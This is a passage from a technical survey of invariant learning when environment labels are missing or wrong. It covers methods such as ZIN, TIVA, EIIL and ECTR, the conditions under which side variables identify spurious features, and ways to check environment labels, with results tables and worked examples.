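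Both conditions are also necessary for ZIN. If the first fails, some split improves the prediction even when the model uses exactly the invariant features. The correct representation is then penalized, and with a large $\lambda$ a different one scores better. If the second fails for some spurious feature, adding that feature to the invariant ones lowers the loss without raising the penalty. These results apply only to ZIN's objective, so they do not rule out that another method could use a less suitable $Z$.

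In graph terms, $Z$ must not be a direct cause or an effect of the label. The time and place of a photograph qualify if they influence the label only through the invariant features. A variable that reveals the label does not qualify, because it makes the label fully predictable within each group, and then even the invariant features are penalized. EIIL in effect uses each example's identity, including its label, as $Z$, which violates the first condition.

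Lin and colleagues tested both conditions in a simulation where the examples lie in a square. The stable feature matches the label 80% of the time everywhere. The spurious feature matches it 99.9% of the time in one half of the square and 80% in the other.

| Variables used to form the groups | Lowest test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 77.25% |
| The coordinate along which the spurious relation changes | 77.21% |
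| The other coordinate (violates condition 2) | 16.84% |
| The input features (violates condition 1) | 25.99% |
| The input features and the label (violates condition 1) | 58.85% |

Neither condition can be fully checked, because both refer to the invariant and spurious features, which are not yet known. If no set of features makes the label independent of $Z$, the first condition must be false. But a spurious feature whose relation to the label never changes with $Z$ cannot be distinguished from an invariant one. Choosing $Z$ therefore depends on knowing how the data arose.

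The next table gives the main results. Accuracies are for the worst test environment, except for land cover, where the model was trained on satellite data from other continents and tested in Africa. In the two simulations, $Z$ was time, and the column headings show how often each feature matched the label, replacing the original headings.

| Data | ERM | EIIL | ZIN | IRM with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
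| Simulation: spurious 99.9% then 70%, stable 90% | 57.31% | 16.80% | 85.36% | 85.47% |
| Simulation: spurious 99.9% then 90%, stable 80% | 7.57% | 59.36% | 64.69% | 65.33% |
| Smiling in celebrity photographs | 47.58% | 50.48% | 67.27% | 75.03% |
| Land cover | 58.31% | 64.79% | 66.06% | – |
| House prices (squared error, lower is better) | 0.670 | 1.391 | 0.482 | 0.682 |

In the simulations, ZIN performed almost as well as IRM. It did better in one simulation, scoring 87.23% compared with IRM's 82.24%, because the four labelled regions formed two pairs of duplicates and ZIN merged each pair. For house prices, $Z$ was the year of construction. The models trained on houses built up to 1950 and predicted the prices of newer ones. IRM's environments were decades, which are convenient but need not match any real change in the market.

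In the celebrity photographs, smiling was spuriously correlated with gender. ZIN had no access to gender but used up to seven other recorded attributes. Its accuracy was 47.62% with one attribute, 63.47% with four and 67.27% with seven, so it needed several attributes to expose the correlation. One of the seven was high cheekbones. Smiling can raise the cheeks, which would make this attribute an effect of the label and violate the first condition.

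For land cover, location worked better as $Z$ than climate (66.06% compared with 62.50%). Lin and colleagues explain that climate directly helps to predict land cover. Location probably does too, to some extent, since forests and deserts are not spread evenly over the Earth. The first condition may therefore hold only approximately for location.

### Features that are unrelated to the label

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, look for a suitable $Z$ among the input features. Their method, TIVA, uses features that are independent of the label. Suppose the label is disease, and that disease and a long exposure both make an image brighter, but exposure is independent of disease. The relation between brightness and disease still changes with exposure, so exposure can serve as $Z$.

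The argument assumes faithfulness, which means that dependences never cancel exactly. Under faithfulness, a feature that is independent of $Y$ is not a descendant of $Y$. Given its direct causes, $Y$ is independent of all its other non-descendants, so the feature satisfies ZIN's first condition. Tan and colleagues then prove that, under ZIN's technical assumptions, TIVA finds the invariant features if the inputs contain a set of features that is independent of $Y$ and exposes every spurious feature.

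Unlike $Y \perp Z \mid X_{\text{inv}}$, independence from the label can be tested without knowing the invariant features. But the requirement excludes many useful variables. In the pneumonia study, any mark that reveals the hospital is strongly related to the label, because pneumonia labels were much more common in one hospital system than in the other. TIVA could not use such a mark, but ZIN could if the hospital affected the label only through the invariant features.

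TIVA is consistent with the impossibility result, because the rival model that Lin and colleagues construct still fits the data and only the assumption of faithfulness excludes it. Suppose a third feature $X_3$ records the environment in process A. In the rival model, $X_2$ and $X_3$ cause $Y$, and $Y$ matches $X_2$ 80% of the time for one value of $X_3$ and 90% for the other. $X_3$ then affects $Y$ without changing how often $Y = 1$. This can happen in practice if, for example, $X_3$ is image blur and blur makes annotators mislabel both classes equally often. Blur is then independent of a balanced label but still one of its causes, so TIVA would split the data by blur and wrongly discard $X_2$.

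The proof also covers only variables in the causal graph, not arbitrary combinations of them. Take $Y = X_1 + N_Y$ and $X_2 = Y + N_2$, where $X_1$ and the noise terms are independent standard normal variables. The combination $X_2 - 2X_1$ is independent of $Y$. But once $X_1$ is known, the combination can be used to recover $X_2$ and is therefore informative about $Y$, which violates ZIN's first condition. This matters for one of TIVA's two versions, which learns combinations by training an encoder whose output should not predict the label. The other version selects features by training a predictor with an adjustable gate on each feature and keeping those whose gates close. A gate may also close on a feature that is related to the label but redundant.

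TIVA's results were uneven. The selecting version reached 79.60% in the easier simulation in the table above, not far below ZIN, but only 34.80% in the harder one. On the celebrity photographs, the learning version scored 60.32%, while the selecting version scored 45.67%, slightly below ERM. Both versions did better than ZIN on house prices (errors of 0.427 and 0.429) and land cover (about 68.3%). The input features in the land-cover experiment included location, so TIVA had access to the variable that had worked best for ZIN.

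### Several features that change with the same environment

Spurious features that change with the same hidden environment tend to be right or wrong together in the pooled data, which is easier to detect when the environments differ strongly. Suppose two features match the label 90% of the time in one environment and 60% in another, with independent errors within each environment. If the environments are equally common, each feature matches the label in 75% of the pool, and both match in $(0.81 + 0.36)/2 = 58.5\%$. The covariance of the two matches is

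$$0.585 - 0.75^2 = 0.0225.$$

A stable feature has the same match rate in both environments, so its matches don't covary with those of the other features. The two spurious features' matches have a correlation of 0.12, which reaches two standard errors with about 280 examples.

A direct link between features can produce the same pattern. Suppose there is only one environment, and each feature matches the label 75% of the time. In 12% of cases, the second feature is right exactly when the first is, and otherwise its errors are independent. Both features again match the label in $0.12 \times 0.75 + 0.88 \times 0.75^2 = 58.5\%$ of cases. The data are identical, but now both features are stable and worth keeping. Such links are common in images, where blur or poor lighting affects many features at once.

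Even without direct links, two features are not enough to recover the environments. Their matches provide three independent frequencies, but there are five unknowns: the share $\alpha$ of the first environment and two match rates for each feature. Three features provide seven frequencies for seven unknowns. Let $d_j$ be the difference between feature $j$'s match rates in the two environments, and $c_{ij}$ the covariance between the matches of features $i$ and $j$. Then

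$$c_{ij} = \alpha(1-\alpha)\,d_i d_j, \qquad \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}} = \alpha(1-\alpha)\,d_1^2.$$

The average product of the three features' deviations from their mean match rates is $\alpha(1-\alpha)(1-2\alpha)\,d_1 d_2 d_3$. Together, these quantities determine $\alpha$ and every match rate, up to swapping the labels of the two environments.

This is a small case of the three-view theorems for mixtures. They require three groups of features, or views, that are independent of one another within each environment. In the simplest version, no environment's distribution of any view may be a weighted combination of the other environments' distributions. In the example, all three match rates must therefore change between environments, so a single spurious feature among stable ones stays undetected.

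With exactly three features, no frequencies are left over to test the independence assumption. A fourth feature gives 15 frequencies for nine unknowns, so the model implies constraints such as $c_{12}c_{34} = c_{13}c_{24} = c_{14}c_{23}$, which most direct links between features would violate.

### Mixtures of interventions

If environments are interventions on a known system, the task is to identify which interventions the pool contains and how common each one is. Kumar and Sinha (2021), in *Disentangling Mixtures of Unknown Causal Interventions*, give the example of the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9, which sometimes cuts DNA at unintended sites that can differ from one animal to the next. They assume that the causal graph and the distribution without interventions are known, which amounts to having one labelled environment.

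Even then, the answer may not be unique. Suppose a 0/1 variable normally equals 1 half the time, but equals 1 in 60% of a mixed sample. All three of these explanations fit:

| Share set to 1 | Share set to 0 | Share left alone | Resulting share of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Kumar and Sinha remove this ambiguity with an exclusion condition, which requires each variable to have at least one value that no intervention sets it to. Only the first explanation meets this condition. They also require every combination of values to have a positive probability without interventions. If a variable were always 0 anyway, nobody could detect an intervention that set it to 0. They prove that under these two conditions, the mixture determines all the interventions and their shares.

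The exclusion condition is mild for variables with many possible values, but for a yes-or-no variable it allows interventions in one direction only. The mixed data cannot confirm the condition, because explanations that violate it fit equally well.

*Learning Mixtures of Unknown Causal Interventions* (Kumar, Shiragur and Uhler, 2024) allows the graph to be unknown but assumes that all equations are linear with normal noise, that each intervention changes the equation of a single variable, and that the number of interventions is fixed. Under these assumptions, each environment has a multivariate normal distribution, and a large enough sample makes it possible to separate a mixture of different normal distributions. Smaller changes require more examples. Identifying which variables the interventions changed requires a separate sample without interventions and a form of faithfulness.

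This result covers Arjovsky's three-variable example. With unlimited data pooled from the environments with $\beta_e = 10$ and $\beta_e = 20$, one can recover both components, and therefore how the relation between $X_2$ and $Y$ changes. In Lin and colleagues' example, the features are 0 or 1, so the shape of the distribution doesn't help identify the components. The method also depends on the noise being normal, because a single skewed distribution can look like a mixture of two normal ones.

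### Hidden confounders with a few values

Similar assumptions can make a causal effect identifiable when the hidden environment affects both $X$ and $Y$. Sood and Shah (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, use the example of insulin doses and blood sugar when the type of diabetes is unrecorded. Suppose one type involves doses that are 4 units higher on average and blood sugar that would be 8 units higher at the same dose. Within each type, doses have variance 1 and each extra unit lowers blood sugar by 1. If the types are equally common, the slope in the pooled data is

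$$-1 + \frac{2 \times 4}{1 + 2^2} = 0.6,$$

so insulin appears to raise blood sugar. If the two types form normal clusters, one can separate them and recover the slope of −1.

Burauel, Eberhardt and Besserve (2024), in *Controlling for discrete unmeasured confounding in nonlinear causal models*, extend this idea to nonlinear equations. They assume that $X$ causes $Y$, that a hidden variable with finitely many values affects the noise in both, and that each noise term follows a mixture of normal distributions. The equations must consist of linear pieces, as in many neural networks, and must be invertible in their noise terms. The joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ then determines the equation for $Y$ and its noise $Z_Y$, apart from a linear rescaling of $Z_Y$ that does not affect the result. Averaging over $Z_Y$ gives

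$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X = x)] = \mathbb{E}_{Z_Y}\left[f_Y(x, Z_Y)\right],$$

even if the distribution of the hidden variable itself remains unidentified.

This approach avoids a central weakness of CaNet, whose pseudo-environment depends only on the input. Burauel and colleagues compute $Z_Y$ from both $X$ and $Y$, so it can contain information about the label that the input lacks. However, their theorem needs a continuous outcome, so it does not cover yes-or-no labels. The model can also be hard to fit. In their unreported tests, variational autoencoders, a common kind of model with hidden variables, did not recover the exact effect even in the simplest linear case.

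For a yes-or-no treatment $X$ and outcome $Y$, one observation per person gives only three independent frequencies, too few to determine the seven unknowns in a model with a two-valued hidden variable. Sood and Shah therefore consider repeated measurements of the same person. If each person's hidden type stays fixed and the treatments are independent given that type, three treatments per person are enough to recover two types that differ in how often they receive treatment. The outcomes under each treatment then reveal the causal effect for each type. Sood and Shah assume that such mixtures are identifiable and list methods for checking the required conditions from data as an open problem.

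### Grouped and time-ordered data

Repeated measurements are one example of grouped data, where we know that certain examples share an environment but not which one. Pairs of examples from the same environment are enough to distinguish processes A and B. In process A, the match rate of $X_2$ is 80% or 90%, so its matches in the two examples have a covariance of $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, while the matches of $X_1$ have zero covariance. In process B, the roles are reversed. Unlike the three-view approach, this comparison works with a single spurious feature.

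Detecting such a small covariance takes about 10,000 pairs, but larger groups make it much easier. With 100 examples per group, the match rate of $X_2$ has a standard deviation of about 0.061 across groups, compared with 0.036 if the true rate were constant. Twenty groups would usually be enough to notice the difference. One can also treat each group as a labelled environment and apply IRM, even if several groups come from the same environment.

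The causal de Finetti theorem uses groups to find the direction of causation. De Finetti's original theorem concerns sequences whose order does not matter, and represents them as independent draws given some hidden quantity. The causal version gives each mechanism its own hidden quantity, such as $\theta$ for the distribution of $X$ and $\psi$ for the distribution of $Y$ given $X$, and assumes that these are independent. For two examples from one group, with $X \to Y$, d-separation gives

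$$X_2 \perp Y_1 \mid X_1,$$

where the subscripts now number the examples. The path through $\theta$ is blocked by $X_1$, and the path through $\psi$ has a collider at $Y_2$. If $Y$ causes $X$ instead, this independence generally fails and $Y_2 \perp X_1 \mid Y_1$ holds. Many groups with at least two examples each can therefore reveal a direction that single examples leave open.

These independences can be tested, and the label's mechanism may differ between groups. But the hidden quantities must be independent of each other. This assumption fails if hospitals with sicker patients also use a looser standard for labelling pneumonia.

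When nobody recorded the groups, the order of the examples may help. In a hidden Markov model, the environment at each step depends only on the environment at the step before. Given the current environment, the previous, current and next examples are independent, so they can serve as the three views of a mixture. For this to work, no environment's distribution can be a weighted combination of the others, and the matrix of transition probabilities must be invertible. With two environments, the matrix is invertible whenever the next environment depends on the current one.

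For process A, suppose the environment stays the same from one example to the next with probability $s$. The covariance between the matches of $X_2$ in examples $k$ steps apart is

$$0.0025\,(2s-1)^k.$$

Neighbouring examples have a covariance of 0.00245 at $s = 0.99$ and zero at $s = 0.5$, which is equivalent to shuffling the data. Successive video frames can also share errors simply because they are nearly identical, which violates the model. Comparing examples at different distances can help detect this, because the hidden Markov model predicts how fast the covariance declines with distance.

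### How much of the labelled performance the methods recover

*Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares methods with and without environment labels. Its method, ECTR, gives more weight to difficult examples within each environment and uses the same weights in the prediction loss and the invariance penalty. ECTR can use recorded environments or, like ZIN, infer them from a side variable. The comparison also includes OOD-TV-Minimax, a variant of ZIN from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025). This variant bases the penalty on the absolute size of the gradient and adjusts the penalty's strength during training.

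The table gives accuracy on the worst group for the photographs and for income prediction from census data, error in the worst environment for house prices, and accuracy in Africa for land cover:

| Method | Environment information | Photographs | Census income | House prices (error) | Land cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 47.12% | 78.54% | 0.642 | 58.35% |
| EIIL | none | 49.45% | 69.94% | 0.931 | 60.16% |
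| TIVA | none | 59.42% | 78.28% | 0.466 | 52.60% |
| ZIN | side variable | 65.67% | 78.67% | 0.518 | 62.25% |
| OOD-TV-Minimax | side variable | 66.38% | 80.24% | 0.489 | 63.72% |
| ECTR | side variable | 71.22% | 81.15% | 0.457 | 63.80% |
| IRM | labels | 72.16% | 78.76% | 0.657 | – |
| ECTR | labels | 73.58% | 81.31% | 0.546 | – |

On the photographs, IRM with environment labels reached 72.16% accuracy, 25 points above ERM's 47.12%. Without those labels, ZIN achieved about 74% of this gain, TIVA 49% and EIIL 9%. ECTR with a side variable achieved 91% of the gain it made with labels. These shares are rough, since each result is an average of three runs and ERM's accuracy had a standard deviation of 7 points. Some experiments also used group identities to define the splits, evaluation or validation, so the methods trained without labels sometimes still relied on environment information.

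This calculation is not possible for the other data sets. On census income, IRM with labels was only 0.2 points better than ERM, so there was almost no gain to recover. On house prices, IRM with decades as environments did slightly worse than ERM, while ZIN and TIVA did much better. On land cover, TIVA's accuracy was below ERM's and almost 16 points below the figure that Tan and colleagues had reported, which suggests that its performance depends heavily on the set-up.

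A high score with a side variable also does not prove that the variable was useful. Wang and colleagues checked by shuffling the variable among the examples. On house prices, where the variable was the year of construction, shuffling raised ECTR's average error from 0.408 to 0.512, so the variable did help. On census income, shuffling hardly changed accuracy, and the inferred groups had almost no relation to the real ones even before shuffling. ECTR's advantage over ERM there probably comes from its weighting of difficult examples, not from anything it inferred about the environments.

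## What wrong environment labels do

Even when every example has an environment label, the labels can be wrong. Some errors only reduce statistical power, so the invariant features still look invariant but exposing the spurious ones takes more data. Other errors make the conclusion invalid because they change the relation between the label $Y$ and its direct causes within the recorded groups, and more data then only increases confidence in the wrong conclusion.

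### Random errors and merged environments

Suppose a spurious feature matches $Y$ 90% of the time in one environment and 60% in another, the two environments are equally common, and clerical errors flip 30% of the environment labels at random. The match rates in the recorded groups are then

$$0.7 \times 90\% + 0.3 \times 60\% = 81\%, \qquad 0.3 \times 90\% + 0.7 \times 60\% = 69\%.$$

The gap shrinks from 30 points to 12, and detecting it at two standard errors takes about 100 examples per group instead of about 15. A stable feature that matches $Y$ 75% of the time in both environments still does so in both recorded groups. In general, an error rate of $r$ multiplies the gap by $1 - 2r$, so the gap disappears at $r = 0.5$. Someone who has estimated $r$ by checking a sample of the labels can divide the observed gap by $1 - 2r$ to recover the true one, but this does not restore the lost precision.

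Peters and colleagues treat each recorded environment as a mixture of underlying conditions. If the distribution of $Y$ given its direct causes is the same in every condition, it is also the same in every mixture. The coverage guarantee of invariant causal prediction therefore still holds when the data are poorly grouped, although the method may identify fewer causes.

Merging environments can remove the contrast between them completely. If a third environment has a match rate of 75%, merging the first two in equal parts leaves two groups with 75% each, and the spurious feature looks stable no matter how much data there is. Peters and colleagues describe pooling as a trade-off, since larger groups make each test more powerful but may hide the differences that the tests are meant to detect. Researchers can try several ways of pooling and combine the results, using a stricter significance level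 to account for the extra tests.

Losing an environment can lead to selecting too many features or too few, as simulations in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) show. In one example, two environments were not enough to choose between the first feature alone and both features together, and adding a third left only the first feature. In another, adding the third environment left only the pair.

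The size of the contrast between environments also matters for IRM. On Colored MNIST, Matymov and colleagues report an accuracy of 66.8% when colour disagreed with the label in 10% of one training environment and 20% of the other, and 72.2% when the rates were 20% and 80%. Part of this improvement is probably because, with rates of 20% and 80%, colour matches the label in exactly half of the pooled images, so even ERM gains nothing by using it. Random errors in 30% of the environment labels would reduce the contrast, turning rates of 10% and 20% into 13% and 17%.

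### Labels that depend on the outcome

Let $X$ be a direct cause of $Y$, with $P(Y = 1 \mid X = 1) = 0.75$. Suppose an example goes into group 1 with probability 0.8 if $Y = 1$ and 0.2 if $Y = 0$, and otherwise into group 2. Then

$$P(Y=1 \mid X=1, \text{group } 1) = \frac{0.75 \times 0.8}{0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2} \approx 0.92,$$

$$P(Y=1 \mid X=1, \text{group } 2) = \frac{0.75 \times 0.2}{0.75 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.8} \approx 0.43.$$

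With a few dozen examples, an invariance test will reject the true cause, because the causal graph has a direct arrow from $Y$ to the group that conditioning on $X$ cannot block. Here, being in group 1 multiplies the odds that $Y = 1$ by four, and being in group 2 divides them by four.

The same arithmetic applies when the environment labels are correct but someone selected the data by outcome. If a hospital archives 80% of its positive scans and 20% of its negative ones, the probability of 0.75 becomes 0.92 in the archive. Comparing this archive with one from a hospital that keeps every scan would make a stable sign of disease look spurious. If the archiving rates are known, weighting each scan by the inverse of its rate restores 0.75.

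A label can also depend on the outcome indirectly. Suppose $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, where $X_2$ is the brightness of an image. The hospital labels have been lost, and someone reconstructs them by sorting the images by brightness. Once $X_2$ is known, the new label adds no information about $Y$. Every set of features that contains $X_2$ therefore passes the invariance test, and every other set fails. Invariant causal prediction then returns $X_2$, the spurious feature, as a direct cause.

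*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) states that error control holds for estimated environments as long as the partition does not involve descendants of $Y$. It suggests forming the environments by clustering on variables that $Y$ does not influence, or by dividing a time series into consecutive blocks.

This rule is easy to break. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) predict failures in trucks' air-pressure systems from data without recorded environments. They create pseudo-environments by clustering the trucks by their residuals from a preliminary classifier. If a residual is the label minus the predicted probability, as is usual, it is positive for every failure and negative for every other truck, so the clusters may largely sort the trucks by outcome. The full method raised accuracy from 90.8% to 92.6%, but it also adds synthetic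 data and reweights the examples, so this gain does not show that the grouping helped.

The extreme case is a grouping that can give every example its own weight, as EIIL's can. Corollary 1 of Lin and colleagues shows that such a grouping violates ZIN's first condition, which requires the invariant features to stay invariant under every split. A grouping also violates this condition if it determines the label, either alone or together with the features.

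To see the consequence for ZIN, put all examples with $Y = 1$ in one pseudo-environment and all those with $Y = 0$ in the other. A constant prediction is perfect within each, so the penalty equals the entire loss $R$, which is the most it can be. The objective becomes

$$R + \lambda R = (1 + \lambda)R,$$

and the predictor that minimizes it is the one ERM would choose. EIIL avoids this exact collapse because its reference model, and therefore its groups, stay fixed.

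Methods that only rebalance groups can use groups defined partly by the label. Sagawa and colleagues, for example, defined groups by bird type and background together, so all the examples in a group had the same label. This is harmless when the aim is to lower the worst group's loss, because the method never compares the distribution of $Y$ across groups. The same groups would be useless as environments for IRM.

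### Groups that record the wrong thing

An environment label may accurately record the hospital when the relevant difference is the scanner. If every hospital uses the same mix of scanners, the spurious relation between scanner and prediction target is the same in all of them, so comparing hospitals cannot expose it.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, tested how much the choice of groups matters. They started from a real chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex. Balancing the training data by sex had not helped, because the model relied on chest drains and ECG wires, which were not equally common in men and women.

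They recreated this situation with digits, chest X-rays, celebrity photographs and online comments. In each data set, a spurious attribute $A$ matched the label in 95% of one subgroup and 80% of the other, and was unrelated to the label in the test data. In the X-ray version, the label was fluid around the lungs, $A$ was a pacemaker, and the subgroup $S$ was the patient's sex. The table shows average test results for two methods that rebalance groups:

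| Groups used in training | Accuracy in the worse $S$ subgroup | Gap between $S$ subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| none (ERM) | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| random | 0.693 | 0.075 |
| $S$ | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| $S$ and label | 0.699 | 0.074 |
| $A$ and label | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| $A$ and label, noise in 50% of group labels | 0.741 | 0.056 |
| $A$, $S$ and label | 0.792 | 0.020 |

Grouping by $S$ did not reduce the gap between the $S$ subgroups, but grouping by $A$ and the label halved it. Across four methods and four data sets, grouping by $S$ lowered overall test performance in 10 of 16 experiments.

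This happens because rebalancing can only scale whole groups up or down. $A$ matches the label for most examples in both $S$ subgroups, so no weighting of these subgroups makes $A$ useless for prediction. Alloula and colleagues calculated how close each grouping could bring the training data to the test distribution, measured by KL divergence. The divergence was 0.527 both without rebalancing and with groups based on $S$, but 0.113 with groups based on $A$ and the label. It predicted test performance well, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97 in absolute value.

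Errors in the group labels did less damage than using the wrong attribute. The two rebalancing methods deteriorated when the noise exceeded 10%, but still beat ERM at 50%. A label that is wrong half the time can still be informative when there are four groups, but not when there are two equally common environments. The other two methods, which used groups based on attributes alone, often did worse than ERM at every noise level.

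Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, found that methods that retrain only the last layer of a network on rebalanced data tolerate less noise in the group labels. With 5% noise, their own method, which needs no group labels, already beat the best methods that use them in tests on several public data sets. The two findings are compatible, because beating ERM is easier than beating a good method that needs no group labels.

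Such errors affect small groups most. Suppose $A$ matches the label in 87.5% of the data, and 5% of the records of $A$ are wrong. Then 11.9% of the data contradicts the spurious correlation and is recorded that way, while another 4.4% only appears to contradict it because $A$ was recorded wrongly. About 27% of the apparent counterexamples therefore don't belong in that group, which rebalancing weights most heavily.

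The damage also varies between data sets. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) uses group labels to compress training data into a few synthetic images while keeping error rates similar across groups. Corrupting half of the group labels raised the difference in error rates from 12.99% to 17.92% on coloured digits, but from 15.73% to 38.48% on photographs of faces.

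Unnecessarily fine groups seem to be a smaller problem than wrong ones. When Alloula and colleagues split their groups in half at random, performance hardly changed. Invariance tests are more sensitive to overly fine groups because they have to estimate the relation to the label within each group, but fine labels can still be merged later.

### Environments that change how the outcome is measured

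Sometimes the environment labels are right, but the environment directly affects $Y$. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017) uses continents as environments when looking for causes of national fertility rates. The method assumes that fertility does not influence which continent a country is on, which is presumably true, and that the continent has no direct influence on fertility, which is harder to defend.

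*Invariant Causal Prediction with Local Models* (2024) gives a similar example about the causes of a disease in several countries. Where health care is poor, a bad outcome is more likely even when all the measured risk factors are the same. The paper therefore lets the equation for $Y$ differ between environments and looks for every variable that is a direct cause in at least one of them.

Differences in outcome label quality have the same effect. Suppose a sign matches the true diagnosis 90% of the time at two hospitals, but 5% of the recorded diagnoses are wrong at one and 25% at the other. If the errors are independent, the sign matches the recorded diagnosis 86% of the time at the first hospital and 70% at the second, so the sign looks spurious.

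Equal error rates would lower both figures equally and leave the sign stable. This fits an experiment by Grunenwald and colleagues, who added more and more errors to the class labels of their texts without changing the shortcut's relation to the label. ERM relied increasingly on the shortcut and failed when that relation reversed, while IRM was largely unaffected.

Filling in missing outcomes can also create differences between environments. In *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data*, Jia and Bradic (2026) study what happens when a separate prediction model supplies the missing values in each environment. If half of the outcomes in one environment are missing and the substitutes are 2 units too high on average, the mean outcome rises by 1 unit. They use the known outcomes in each environment to correct for this bias. In their tests, which included data on bike rentals, the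 corrected method predicted better even when the substitutes were moderately biased.

If the environments differ only in how noisy the measurement of $Y$ is, *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* suggests testing whether the regression coefficients are equal across environments and ignoring the spread of the residuals. If one hospital simply records higher values than another, a random-intercept model may suit the data better. This model gives each environment its own constant, which raises or lowers all predictions there, and averages over these constants for a new environment. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) points out that representations learned this way can have a lower risk than invariant ones because they may keep features that are predictive but not invariant.

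### Useful features lost to excessive invariance

A method can also discard invariant features. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DivIL*, call this over-invariance and define it as keeping a subset of the invariant features that predicts as well as the full set in the training data but not in the test data. For example, two signs of a disease might always occur together in training, so that either one is enough. A predictor that keeps only one fails at a clinic where that sign is often absent. Wang and colleagues blame a lack of diverse environments and overly strong penalties. Wrong environment labels can have the same result, because they can make a stable feature look unstable, and the method then penalizes it.

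The simulation had eight invariant features with four different noise levels. Networks trained with IRMv1 and V-REx responded much more weakly to some of these features than to others. The penalties may not have caused this, because even the noisiest feature alone could separate the two classes about 98% of the time. The features were therefore largely redundant, and any training method might have neglected some of them.

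Cao and colleagues varied the strength of an invariance penalty while predicting the remaining life of simulated aircraft engines. The error was 111.48 without the penalty, 107.60 at a strength of 1 and 108.85 at a strength of 10, which they interpret as a U-shape. But each figure comes from a single run. When they repeated the strength of 1 with five random seeds, the average error was 108.74, almost the same as at a strength of 10. The results suggest that some invariance helped, but not that too much did harm. Grunenwald and colleagues provide clearer evidence of harm in their experiment on film reviews, where a stronger penalty lowered accuracy on the original reviews.

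### What one can check

A simple first check is whether a classifier can predict the environment labels from the inputs and $Y$ together. If even a good classifier with plenty of data does no better than chance, the labels contain no usable contrast. Labels can still be useful when accuracy is low. In process A of Lin and colleagues' counterexample, the labels are enough to identify the stable feature, yet the best possible classifier predicts the environment correctly only 52.5% of the time from the inputs alone and 55% from the inputs and $Y$ together. High accuracy doesn't prove that the labels are good, because labels that depend on the outcome are also predictable, and near-perfect accuracy from the inputs alone is a sign that the environments do not overlap.

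Cao and colleagues instead estimate how much information a representation contains about the environment and about the label. In the engine data, the estimated information about the label rose from 0.22 in the raw inputs to 0.66 in the learned representation. At least one of these estimates must be wrong, because a representation computed from the inputs cannot contain more information about the label than the inputs do.

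Zhou and colleagues propose a second check, which is to calculate each feature's correlation with $Y$ in every environment and take the difference between the highest and the lowest value. The median of these differences over the features of an ERM network serves as a measure of diversity. It was higher for the high-diversity versions of their three image data sets, on which IRM also did better:

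| Data set | Measure, low diversity | Measure, high diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Celebrity photographs | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Waterbirds | 0.22 | 0.42 |

In the low-diversity version of Colored MNIST, colour had the same relation to the label in every environment, so the measure can be 0.12 without any real contrast between environments. Like the separation $\gamma$, it can miss stable combinations of unstable features. The median can also be small when a few spurious features vary strongly but most features are stable.

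Comparing a feature's correlation with $Y$ across environments can also mislead. In the model $Y = X_1 + N(0, 1)$, raising the variance of $X_1$ from 1 to 4 raises its correlation with $Y$ from 0.71 to 0.89, although the equation for $Y$ stays the same. In the outcome-dependent groups above, the correlation can stay the same while the conditional probability changes. If $X$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and matches $Y$ 75% of the time for both values, its correlation with $Y$ is 0.42 in both groups, but $P(Y = 1 \mid X = 1)$ is 0.92 in one and 0.43 in the other. Comparing the conditional probabilities would reveal the problem.

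A third check is to leave out one environment at a time, train on the others and test on the one left out. A large drop in performance shows that the left-out environment differs from the others, but not whether the cause is a spurious feature, noisier outcomes or a different way of measuring outcomes. Similar performance across environments is also ambiguous, because randomly chosen groups would give almost the same result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that similar risks across the observed environments do not prove robustness in a new one unless the new one is related to them, and that training on arbitrary partitions may optimize the wrong kind of robustness.

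None of these checks can establish that $Y$ did not influence the environment labels. Base rates of 80% and 20% in two groups could mean that someone sorted the examples by outcome, or that two hospitals treat different patients. Records of how the labels were assigned can settle this. If patients were assigned to hospitals by postcode before any diagnosis, the diagnosis cannot have affected which hospital they attended, but it could have if they were referred there after a positive test.
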